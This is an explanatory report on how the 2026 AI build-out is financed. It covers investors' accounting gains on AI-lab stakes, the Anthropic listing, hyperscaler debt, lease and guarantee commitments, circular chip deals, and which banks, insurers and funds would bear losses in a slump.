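American accounting rules generally let a company record a small stake in a private firm at the price it paid until somebody buys similar shares at a different price. The company then revalues its whole stake at the new price and reports any increase as profit, usually under "other income", without having sold anything.

After Anthropic's May funding round, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which quotes Amazon's quarterly filing. Amazon's second-quarter profit included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, most of it from Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic* (2026). This other income was three times AWS's operating income in the following quarter.

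Such gains can greatly distort results, as Amazon's third quarter showed. Its operating profit rose to $28.1 billion from $17.4 billion a year earlier, when special charges had held it down. But its net profit fell 2.4%, to $20.7 billion, mainly because the third quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic that was not repeated. Net profit alone therefore hid a very good quarter for Amazon's own business, and it overstated how well that business had done in the previous quarter.

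The ECB's November review attributes other income at Alphabet and Amazon to their Anthropic stakes and notes that Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Much of this profit comes from the same source, because a single funding round can raise the reported earnings of several of the largest S&P 500 companies in the same quarter.

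A funding round at a lower valuation would reverse some of the gains. Suppose a company pays $2 billion for 10% of a lab. A later round values the lab at $100 billion, so the company reports a profit of $8 billion. If the next round values the lab at only $60 billion, the company must report a loss of $4 billion, although its stake is still worth $4 billion more than it paid. Neither the profit nor the loss involves cash, and the loss would not stop a hyperscaler from paying its debts. The greater harm would come if the lab then raised less money and ordered less computing from the companies that own stakes in it.

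A private AI lab can postpone a lower valuation by not raising money. Its owners must still write down their stakes if they conclude that the stakes have lost value, but without a new share price they have considerable room for judgement.

### Who holds the stakes, and who has borrowed

Amazon and Alphabet are among the largest outside owners of Anthropic. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the lab reorganised in October 2025. Because that stake is so large, Microsoft has to include its share of OpenAI's losses in its own results, and a higher valuation in a funding round does not automatically raise Microsoft's profit. Venture capital funds, state investment funds, asset managers and employees own much of the rest of both labs.

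The big technology companies paid for their stakes in private AI firms mostly with profits from their other businesses. They now also borrow heavily, but lenders rely on the whole company's ability to repay, so a fall in Anthropic's valuation would not by itself allow a lender to demand money from Amazon.

In 2025 SoftBank took out an $8.5 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term finance, to invest in OpenAI. It also raised the amount it could borrow against its shares in the chip designer Arm to $20 billion. In March 2026 it arranged another bridge loan of $40 billion, due within a year, mostly to buy more of OpenAI. Arm's share price and OpenAI's valuation would probably fall together in an AI slump. SoftBank's lenders would then want more security just as the assets it could sell had lost value.

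Much less is known about borrowing by other owners. Private funds rarely publish how much they borrow, and no public statistics cover the loans employees take out against their shares, for instance to pay tax on them.

### What changes when a lab lists

Once an AI lab is listed, its share price changes throughout the trading day. Anthropic's shares ended their first day, 19 November, 17% above the offer price, although American share indices hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 24 November they had fallen as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). Ten days later they reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 that morning (每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper, 2026, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

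The company's value rose by nearly $900 billion between its low and its record, although no new quarterly accounts came out in between. Only a small part of its shares can trade so far, which tends to make the price more volatile. But private valuations are steady largely because nobody is trading the shares. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation dates from before the autumn sell-off, and its owners may have lost a good deal of money since then without any record of it.

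These swings will affect Amazon's and Alphabet's reported profits. Once a stake has a market price, its owner revalues it at the end of every quarter. An owner of 10% of Anthropic would have about 1.8 billion shares, so a $10 change in the share price on the last trading day of December would change its quarterly profit by about $18 billion before tax, roughly what AWS earns in three months.

More savers now bear the risk too. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). At the offer price, 20% would be about $16 billion. It was about to join the Nasdaq 100 index in early December, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), so more index funds will have to buy its shares.

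Some of these buyers will use borrowed money, which is much easier with listed shares. American brokers can lend a customer up to half the price of a share, and must ask for more money (a margin call) when the customer's equity falls below a quarter of the share's value. Someone who bought at $124.17 with half the money borrowed would owe about $62 a share and get a margin call at about $83. The shares had closed below that price only ten days before.

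Going public has made Anthropic itself safer, however. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale added $81.3 billion. About $70 billion of its spending commitments fall due within twelve months, so it could probably pay its suppliers for a year or more without new money from investors. OpenAI, still private in early December and losing over $10 billion a quarter, depends much more on its next funding round, and investors in that round will look at Anthropic's share price before agreeing on a price for OpenAI.

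## Company filings: debt, leases and circular deals

Until 2026 the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centres with cash from their older businesses. If they were wrong about AI, the losses would fall mainly on their own shareholders. When a company borrows the money or signs a fifteen-year lease, its mistake also becomes a problem for its lenders or its landlord's lenders.

### From earnings to borrowing

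Suppose a company's business brings in $100 billion of cash a year. It spends $40 billion on data centres and pays $40 billion to its shareholders. If it raises its data-centre spending to $95 billion and keeps paying shareholders the same amount, it has to get another $35 billion a year from other sources, even though its business is just as profitable.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied ten large American technology companies from 2018 to early 2026. By the end of that period, the companies that build data centres were investing almost as much as their operations brought in and relying more on debt, according to EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026). Chipmakers could still pay for their own expansion. Amazon has since invested more than its operations brought in, leaving a cash shortfall of $42.4 billion in the year to September.

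The Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report has a section on this borrowing, which none of the previous five editions had. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, the Fed's name for this kind of infrastructure, Lichtenberg reports, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. This made up about 31% of the debt issued in 2026 by non-financial companies with investment-grade ratings (BBB- or better), up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed puts the total outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion. If that figure covers the same kinds of debt, around 60% of it is less than a year old, so lenders have hardly any record of how it performs.

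The true total is probably higher than the Fed's count, which covers bonds sold on public markets and those sold to large institutions under Rule 144A, an exemption that lets such buyers trade unregistered securities among themselves. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed left out placements that borrowers negotiate directly with a few lenders. Many private credit funds lend this way. Other broad estimates for 2026 range from $570 billion to $680 billion. Investment-grade bonds alone total about $368 billion.

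The Bank of England's percentage is much smaller. It expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The two figures are compatible because the Fed includes more kinds of borrower and compares them with a smaller market.

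The Bank of England thinks borrowing on this scale could be adding to "upward pressure on global real interest rates", according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Higher rates would lower the value of AI-linked stocks.

The largest borrowers can easily afford what they owe today. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expects the debt of Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle to exceed $800 billion before the end of 2026, though EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had done so by mid-year. The five hyperscalers among them generated more than $500 billion in operating cash in 2025, so the group's debt equals less than two years of that cash. But they now spend the cash on data centres almost as fast as it comes in. To pay down debt, they would have to build less, which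 would reduce their suppliers' sales.

### Promises that accounts do not record as debt

Debt is only part of what the companies have promised to pay. Suppose a hyperscaler signs a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year on a building that will open in 2028. Under American accounting rules, the lease goes on its balance sheet when it starts using the building, as a liability of about $10 billion, the value of the 15 payments discounted at 5.5%. Until then, the promise appears only in a footnote to the accounts.

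A take-or-pay contract requires the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity even if it needs less. A company that has promised to buy $5 billion of computing a year still pays $5 billion if it can use only $3 billion worth. The company normally records nothing until the computing is delivered.

A residual value guarantee is a promise that an asset will be worth at least a certain amount on a certain date. If a company guarantees $8 billion and the asset turns out to be worth $5 billion, the company pays the owner $3 billion. A tenant that gives such a guarantee to its landlord records a debt only if it thinks it will probably have to pay.

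These promises are off-balance-sheet commitments, but companies disclose the amounts. It is harder to find out who has borrowed against them. A developer with a signed lease from Microsoft can borrow far more cheaply than it could on its own credit, because the lender expects Microsoft's rent to repay the loan. The developer usually borrows through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns one asset and has no other business. If the vehicle fails, its lenders have a claim on the building and the lease, but normally not on the developer's other property.

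### Meta's Hyperion project

Meta is building Hyperion, a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana, using all of this except a take-or-pay contract. In October 2025 it moved the project into a joint venture, keeping 20% while funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80%. A vehicle on Blue Owl's side then sold bonds to pay for the buildings and for long-lived power and cooling equipment. Lichtenberg reports that the bonds are rated A+ and yield 6.58%. Meta will rent the whole campus when it opens, and the rent will repay the bondholders.

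Those bondholders lent to a company whose main asset was a building site, so they needed strong promises from Meta. But Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. If the borrower repaid $27 billion in equal yearly payments over 20 years at 6.58%, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year. After four years, it would have paid nearly $10 billion, mostly interest, and would still owe $24 billion.

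Under a residual value guarantee, if Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is by then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta must pay the difference in cash, up to $28 billion. Meta has recorded no debt for this guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable", according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a small advisory firm's study of the filings. *Off the Books* (Shaping Tomorrow, 2026) links such arrangements to the short life of AI hardware. Companies do not want to commit to a building for 20 years when they cannot tell what equipment they will need in six, so they sign shorter leases and add a guarantee.

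Meta could have borrowed the money itself for less, since its own long-dated bonds yielded a little under 6% at the time. In return for the higher rate, it can leave the deal after four years and has kept the full debt off its balance sheet.

Meta would most likely leave during an AI slump, when few other companies would want a huge data centre in rural Louisiana, so its payment under the guarantee could be close to the $28 billion cap. Shareholders would have a very bad year, but that is about a quarter of the cash that Meta's operations brought in during 2025, and bondholders would still get most or all of their money. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt behind the build-out to move gradually onto the technology companies' own balance sheets, much as banks took back the assets of their off-balance-sheet vehicles in 2007, and the companies' credit ratings to suffer.

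### Three trillion dollars or four

Three central banks added up such commitments in November 2026 and got different totals.

| | Federal Reserve | ECB | Bank of England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle | The same seven and Anthropic | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX |
| Debt already on the books | Left out | Left out | Included |
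| Total | Over $3 trillion | Over $4 trillion | Just over $4 trillion |

The Fed's total consists of more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. Cape Fear Advisors reads the Fed's chart as showing about $3.07 trillion in mid-2026, roughly $900 billion less than the ECB's total for the same date. The two banks used different methods, but Anthropic could account for most of the gap. Its contracts would total $700 billion if they ran for ten years at the $70 billion due in the next twelve months.

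*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) names the six companies in the Bank's count. Excluding their roughly $700 billion of ordinary debt leaves a little over $3 trillion, which is closer to the Fed's figure, though the Fed's covers a different list of firms.

All three banks probably count some of the same money more than once. Suppose Anthropic promises Amazon $10 billion for computing, and Amazon promises $4 billion for rent and $5 billion for chips to provide it. The promises add up to $19 billion, but only $10 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers and investors. Including Anthropic, as the ECB did, makes double counting more likely. The larger total is still useful because Amazon would owe its $9 billion even if Anthropic failed.

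### How much of the total could become a loss

The Fed describes its figure as undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, and Barr called it a "potential maximum nominal value". Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings closest to 30 June 2026 and got $3.18 trillion, slightly above its reading of the Fed's chart.

Of that, $1.93 trillion is purchase and supply contracts, $1.14 trillion is leases that have not started, and only $115 billion, about 4%, is guarantees for other companies. Microsoft has the most leases, at $329.1 billion. Alphabet has $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content, so some of the total is unrelated to AI. On this reading, most of the total is large, profitable companies' own rent and orders.

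If the companies pay the $1.14 trillion of rent evenly over 15 years, it is worth about $760 billion today at an interest rate of 5.5%. They lose money only if the buildings earn less than the rent. If demand for AI were so weak that every building earned only 60% of its rent, the tenants would lose $456 billion over 15 years before discounting, or about $30 billion a year among seven companies that earn many times as much.

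This is a good answer to anyone who reads the $3 trillion as hidden debt, but a weaker one to the Fed, which is concerned about how losses could spread between companies. Developers and suppliers have also borrowed against the leases and orders, so the other 96% matters to their lenders. Cape Fear Advisors accepts this and treats the $3 trillion as a measure of how far losses could spread.

The seven companies also share the total unevenly. Microsoft's unstarted leases equal about two and a half times its operating cash flow for the year to June 2025. Oracle's filing for the quarter to November 2025 listed $248 billion of unstarted leases, nearly all for data centres and mostly running for 15 to 19 years. That was about twelve times its annual operating cash flow. If an AI slowdown left both companies with half-empty buildings, the leases would be a bad investment for Microsoft, but Oracle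 might have trouble paying the rent.

The guarantees have also grown since June. On 17 August Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of obligations at a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI is to be the tenant. Nvidia must pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. Its liability begins only as each lease starts, and the cap declines over 20 years. This contract nearly doubles the seven companies' guarantees, to $220 billion, or about 7% of the rebuilt total. Nvidia's next quarterly filing, which should update the figure, was due by 4 December, but it was reported that day that the filing would be late.

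### Circular deals

OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with AMD is one of the clearest cases of circular financing. OpenAI promised to install enough AMD processors to use six gigawatts of electricity. In return, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI receives that right in batches as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets, the last of which is $600. If OpenAI receives every batch, it gets back a large part of what it paid for the chips, in the form of AMD shares.

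The IMF reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to Vamvakidis and Wu. This financing covers 68% of the promised revenue, so even if the customers spend all of it on keeping their promises, they still need another $450 billion. Although they don't have to repay the equity, they must also repay the $650 billion of debt. That brings the total they need from sales or new investors to $1.1 trillion plus interest.

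Some of this money may never be paid. In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab installed Nvidia's chips, but early in 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion. When promised financing shrinks, the promised orders usually shrink too.

Suppliers in other industries, such as aircraft and car makers, also finance their customers. A chipmaker with spare cash may judge a young cloud firm better than a bank would, and if businesses later pay for the computing, the deal has just got a data centre built sooner. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether businesses will pay.

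Circular deals also expose one company to several losses from the same customer. Suppose a chipmaker makes $50 billion in profit a year, $7 billion of it from selling $10 billion of chips to a specialist cloud firm. It bought a stake in that firm for $3 billion and now values it at $6 billion. It has also guaranteed that the chips the firm pledged as collateral for a $12 billion loan will sell for at least $8 billion.

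Then AI demand slows and the cloud firm goes bankrupt. The chipmaker loses the $7 billion it would have earned on new orders and writes off its $6 billion stake. The lenders seize the pledged chips but get only $3 billion for them, because other struggling firms are selling chips too, and the chipmaker has to pay the lenders another $5 billion under its guarantee. The chipmaker's profit for the year drops by $18 billion, or 36%, whereas losing an ordinary customer of the same size would have cost it $7 billion. The lenders get back $8 billion in total and still lose $4 billion.

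The chipmaker pays only the $5 billion in cash, so this one failure would not threaten it. But the buyers of the seized chips may not need new ones next year. The low price also means the chipmaker would owe more on its other guarantees if more customers failed, and in an AI slowdown they might well fail together. Three such bankruptcies in a year would cost it $54 billion, more than its whole profit.

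Nvidia is exposed to OpenAI in three ways, because it sells chips for the data centres that OpenAI uses, owns part of the lab, and has guaranteed payments at the Ohio campus. Nvidia earned about $120 billion in the year to January 2026, so the full $105 billion would be less than one year's profit at that level. But profit would be unlikely to stay that high if OpenAI could no longer pay its rent.

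### How long chips last and how long loans run

A chip can become uneconomic while it still works, because newer chips do the same job with less electricity. Shaping Tomorrow puts the useful life of AI hardware at four to six years, and the companies' own accounts use similar figures. Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of most servers over up to six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was developing faster.

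The choice of period affects reported profits. If a company buys $100 billion of chips, it records a yearly cost of $16.7 billion over six years or $25 billion over four. Its profit is $8.3 billion higher in each of the first four years with the longer period, and lower in the last two. The total cost is the same, but a fast-growing company always has more new chips than old ones, so an optimistic assumption can raise its reported profits for a long time.

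Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years, and that big technology companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, replied that month that his company's Nvidia chips from 2020 were still fully booked, and that a batch from 2022 whose contract had ended was rented again at about 95% of the original price. Both men had money at stake, since Burry was betting against Nvidia and CoreWeave borrows against its chips. Unlike Burry, Intrator had actual prices to cite, but they come from a time when computing was scarce. Old chips hold their value when there are not enough new ones, and a slowdown would end that shortage.

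A lender cares about the chips' value throughout the loan. The table tracks $10 billion of chips that secure an $8 billion loan.

| End of year | Value if chips lose 20% a year | Value if chips lose 35% a year | Debt left if the borrower repays in equal parts | Debt left if the borrower repays at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
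| 4 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 8.0, now due |

If the borrower repays steadily, the lender is safe when the chips lose 20% of their value a year and only slightly short in the second and third years when they lose 35%. If the whole loan falls due at the end, the lender is badly exposed at either rate and depends on the borrower finding a new loan.

Feeley (2026) argues in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* that private credit has lent so much against short-lived collateral that the American government will end up with the risk. Whether that happens depends largely on the repayment terms. The better-known loans against chips look like the steady case in the table. CoreWeave, for example, has to repay its $7.5 billion loan of 2024 within about five years of borrowing the money, using payments its customers have already contracted to make. For lenders on these terms,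 a customer that stops paying is a bigger risk than falling chip prices.

Loans for buildings run much longer. Slok (2026), the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm active in this kind of lending, argues that pension funds are safer lenders than banks for a data centre with a useful life of 20 years. He is right that this reduces the danger of a run, but 20 years is the life of the walls, the cooling and the power connection. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that a data centre using one gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion is for Nvidia's chips and systems. The company using the building has to replace those every few years. If it decides not to, the lender is left with a large building and a good electricity supply.

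Chipmakers that guarantee resale values may have to pay more on chips they have already sold when they release faster ones, because each new release makes the old chips worth less.

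## Supervisory data: which lenders and funds would bear the losses

When a data centre fails, the loss can pass through several parties before it reaches those who bear it. For example, the owners of a $10 billion site might put in $2 billion and borrow the other $8 billion. Suppose the tenant, a specialist cloud firm, runs out of money and leaves, and the best offer for the site is $6 billion. The lenders are paid first, so the owners lose everything they put in and the lenders lose $2 billion, a quarter of what they lent.

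Lenders seldom share such a loss equally. Developers often split their debt into a senior slice, which is repaid first, and a junior slice, which pays more interest because it is repaid second. In the table, the senior slice is $5 billion and the junior slice is $3 billion.

| Sale price of the site ($ billion) | Owners' loss, out of 2 | Junior lenders' loss, out of 3 | Senior lenders' loss, out of 5 |
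|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

At $6 billion, the senior lenders get all their money back and the junior lenders lose two-thirds of theirs. Life insurers, private credit funds and funds that buy high-yield bonds (rated below BBB-) hold the riskier slices of real data-centre debt, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*.

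Some of these holders have also borrowed money. If a private credit fund owns the whole $3 billion junior slice and borrowed half the money from a bank, it gets $1 billion back but owes the bank $1.5 billion. Its investors lose their entire $1.5 billion and the bank loses $500 million.

The bank would be much safer if the fund had made ten such loans at ten sites. The fund would have lent $30 billion, half of it from its investors. Each failure would cost the fund $2 billion, so seven sites could fail before the bank lost anything. If each site had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of eight or more failing would be about one in 600 million. But if all ten sites had the same tenant, the chance would be 5%. The risk for real data centres is somewhere in between, since a few AI labs and cloud firms rent a large part of them.

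If a chipmaker or hyperscaler has guaranteed the site's value, that company pays before the lenders lose anything. Fed governor Michael Barr made this point in a speech on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He also estimated that large cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion of equity in AI labs and cloud start-ups. The investors can afford to lose that money, but the start-ups depend on it until they have enough paying customers, so a tenant may fail because its suppliers have stopped funding it.

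Banks often lend while a data centre is under construction and expect an insurer or bond investors to replace them once the tenant moves in. If demand for AI drops before the building opens, the bank may find no one to take over the loan and be left with a claim on an unfinished site.

### Large American banks

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies involved, according to the Fed's November report. EconoTimes says that total covers large technology firms, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and electricity companies. The risks vary widely among these borrowers. Microsoft would almost certainly repay its banks even if all its AI spending were wasted. A utility that has built a power line for a cancelled data centre may be able to recover the cost from its other customers, but a developer with one site and one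 tenant has no such protection.

The private credit part of the $1 trillion is the hardest to interpret. Banks had committed $2.6 trillion to non-bank lenders and other financial firms at the end of 2025, and about a quarter of that, roughly $650 billion, was for private equity and private credit funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of its May 2026 report. If the $1 trillion includes all of the $650 billion, much of the total is lending to funds that mostly finance ordinary businesses, such as software firms and chains of dental clinics. If the Fed counted only the part connected with AI, a larger share of the total is at risk in an AI slump.

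The banks would lose far less than their $1 trillion of exposure. The six largest American banks had roughly $1 trillion of common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, at the end of 2025, and they earned more than $150 billion that year. The Fed's group probably includes more than these six, so it has more capital. If a fifth of the exposure defaulted and the banks recovered 60% of what they were owed, they would lose $80 billion, or about half a year's profit for the six. If they lost a quarter of everything, as the lenders did in the $10 billion example, the loss would be $250 billion. They would probably survive that too, though they would lend much less for some time. A loss that large could happen only if Microsoft and the utilities also failed to pay.

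The banks' capital is somewhat weaker than it looks, because they also have losses on bonds. At the end of 2025, the market value of banks' bonds was $300 billion below the value in their accounts, according to the Federal Reserve. Yields have risen since then, so the gap has probably widened. Such losses do little harm unless a bank has to sell the bonds, as Silicon Valley Bank did in March 2023 when depositors withdrew their money. In an AI slump, investors would probably buy government bonds, which would shrink the gap. This would not help if rising yields had caused the slump.

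The group total also doesn't show whether any one bank has lent too much to a single developer. In 2025, for example, JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG led a $38 billion loan for data centres that Oracle will rent. Banks that lead a loan this large plan to sell most of it to other lenders, and have to keep it if those buyers disappear. The Fed's count covers American bank holding companies, so it may also leave out some lending by foreign banks like MUFG.

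Barr is less worried about direct losses than about other channels. According to EconoTimes, his reasons are that the debt behind the AI boom is still limited and the largest banks have strong capital. The figures support his view for now, but if companies keep borrowing as fast as they did in 2026, the debt will not stay limited for long.

### Life insurers and pension funds

American life insurers had $11.2 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, including money they invest at their customers' risk. The Federal Reserve says they have moved steadily into riskier assets that are hard to sell, which has helped private credit grow. Some insurers belong to the same groups as the lenders. Apollo, for example, owns Athene, a large seller of annuities, and invests part of Athene's money in loans that Apollo arranges.

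Leverage at the largest life insurers is in the top quarter of its historical range. For example, an insurer with assets of 100 might have capital of 8. If it holds 4 in data-centre debt and that debt loses a quarter of its value, the insurer loses 1, or an eighth of its capital. That loss would be serious but survivable on its own, but the insurer probably also holds shares, property and corporate bonds that would lose value in the same slump.

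An insurer can come under pressure even if every borrower keeps paying. American rules require a life insurer to hold about three times as much capital against a BB-rated bond as against a BBB-rated one. If rating agencies downgrade many data-centre bonds at once, insurers may try to sell them to avoid holding the extra capital, but the usual buyers are other insurers. Customers can't easily start a run on a life insurer, though, because most annuities carry a charge for early withdrawal. This gives an insurer much longer to recover than a bank with online depositors.

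Pension funds invest in the private equity funds that own data centres, in the credit funds that lend to data centres, and in corporate bonds. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, raised its target for private debt from 5% to 8% of its assets in 2024. If a fund with 8% of its assets in private debt had a quarter of that in AI projects, and those loans lost a quarter of their value, the fund would lose 0.5% of its assets.

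The same fund would lose far more on its shares. If it keeps 40% of its money in a fund that tracks world share prices, about 7.4% of its assets are in the six large AI-linked companies. If their share prices fell 40%, the fund would lose 3% of its assets, six times as much as it would lose on the bad loans. Lagarde (2026), the president of the ECB, reached a similar conclusion in a letter to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November. She expects a slowdown to hurt the euro area mainly through falling share prices and market contagion, because its exposure to AI-related debt "remains low for now".

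Pension funds can usually wait for prices to recover, but borrowing can force them to sell. In September 2022, British pension schemes that had used borrowed money and derivatives to match their future payments got margin calls when government bond prices fell. They sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank of England began buying bonds. Supervisors may therefore learn more from a pension fund's borrowing than from its share of AI loans.

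### Bond funds and private credit funds

High-yield bond funds hold debt from firms such as CoreWeave, which sold $2 billion of bonds at 9.25% in May 2025. Most of these funds borrow little, so they cannot lose more than their investors put in. But investors can withdraw on any day, and some of the bonds may take weeks to sell at a fair price.

If a fund worth 100 has 10 in AI bonds and those lose a quarter of their value, the fund is worth 97.5. If savers then withdraw a tenth of their money, the manager has to raise 9.75. The AI bonds may sell only at a very low price, so the manager sells bonds of airlines, hospitals and car-parts makers instead. Those companies could then have to pay more to borrow, even though they have no connection to AI, and AI bonds make up a larger share of the remaining savers' money than before the withdrawals.

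Holdings of safer bonds can be concentrated too. Pimco, a large manager of bond funds, reportedly bought about $18 billion of the $27 billion debt for Meta's Hyperion campus. It holds the bonds for many clients, and Meta's guarantee makes a large loss unlikely. But if those clients wanted to sell, it's unclear who could buy that much quickly.

Private credit funds for large institutions usually lock up investors' money for years. Ordinary savers are more likely to own a business development company (BDC), an American type of fund that lends to private firms and pays most of its income to shareholders. BDCs listed on a stock exchange don't face withdrawals, though their share price can fall sharply. Unlisted BDCs generally offer to buy back about 5% of their shares each quarter. By autumn 2026, BDC prices had fallen and funds were limiting withdrawals, according to 樊.

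BDCs borrow far less than banks do, relative to their capital. American law lets them owe up to twice their capital, and many owe about as much as their capital. If a BDC has $100 million of loans and $50 million of debt, and the $10 million it has lent to AI projects loses a quarter of its value, its capital drops from $50 million to $47.5 million. A bank that lent to it would lose money only if the BDC's loans lost more than half their value. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2025) found that BDCs have much more capital relative to their risks than banks do.

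A disappointment in AI might even help some of these funds. Around a fifth of BDC loans have gone to software companies, and investors have worried that AI would take those companies' customers. If AI improves or spreads more slowly than expected, the software companies are more likely to repay. A fund that has lent to both software companies and data centres is therefore partly protected.

### Hedge funds

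Hedge fund leverage is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a few funds account for much of it, according to 樊. US figures show that hedge funds' total assets rose 15% in a year to $13.7 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, which is almost half the total for all US banks and credit unions.

These funds borrow mainly to trade government bonds, interest-rate derivatives and shares, and data-centre loans are probably a small part of what they own. The leverage figure makes some of them look riskier than they are. A fund with $1 of its own money might borrow $9, buy $10 of government bonds and sell futures on the same amount of bonds. The Fed's broadest measure would count both the bonds and the futures and put the fund's leverage at 20. But if bond prices fall, the fund gains about as much on the futures as it loses on the bonds.

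If the fund's lenders will finance only 80% of the bonds' value instead of 90%, it can hold bonds worth only five times its own money rather than ten, and has to sell half of them. A fund that loses money on chipmakers' shares may also have to sell something to bring its leverage back down, and government bonds are usually the easiest thing to sell. A fall in AI-linked stocks could therefore disturb the market that governments rely on to borrow.

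The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warns that if heavily indebted funds had to sell in a severe crisis, they could pass the stress back to the banks that finance them. The Bank thinks selling by hedge funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields in 2026, but it saw little effect on other markets. The limited spread is mildly reassuring, but French bonds fell for reasons specific to France, and a large AI sell-off would hit the same funds in many markets at once.

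Barr wants banks to keep watching their trading partners for large AI positions. The collapse of the private investment firm Archegos in March 2021 shows why. Archegos had borrowed from several banks to bet on a few media and technology shares, and each bank knew how much it had lent but not how much the others had. When the shares fell, Archegos could not meet its margin calls, and the banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

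### How losses can return to the banks

The ECB says a correction in AI-related assets would not materially hurt European banks through their own holdings, but could reach them through their "strong links with non-banks". This could happen if a bank has lent little to AI companies but a great deal to funds that have lent to those companies.

Banks' links to these funds include credit lines, which are promises to lend up to a fixed amount whenever the borrower asks. Credit lines cost banks almost nothing in good times, because most borrowers use only part of them. In March 2020, American companies drew hundreds of billions of dollars within weeks because they feared they would not be able to borrow later. Private credit funds could do the same in an AI slump, and banks would have to lend just when they wanted to hold on to their cash. The Fed's $2.6 trillion figure includes these promises,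 which is one reason it overstates what banks have lent.

Banks also make ordinary loans to funds, and the capital rules encourage this. If a bank lends directly to a mid-sized company, American rules generally treat the whole loan as risky. If it lends to a fund that holds many such loans, and the fund's investors take the first losses, the rules can treat only a fifth of the loan as risky, so the bank needs about a fifth as much capital. The lower requirement is sensible as long as the companies' troubles are unrelated. But a fund that specialises in data centres may look diversified while holding loans that could all fail at once, as in the ten-site example.

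Banks and funds are also linked by synthetic risk transfers, in which a bank keeps its loans but pays an investor to cover some of the losses. For example, a bank that has lent $10 billion to developers might pay a credit fund a yearly fee to cover the first $1 billion of losses. The fund normally hands over the $1 billion at the start, so the bank doesn't have to rely on it to pay later. The fund would bear all of a $600 million loss, but if the loans lost $1.5 billion, the bank would bear $500 million. Because the fund would bear the losses in most outcomes, the bank's supervisor lets it hold less capital. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley was reportedly considering a transfer of this kind for some of its data-centre lending.

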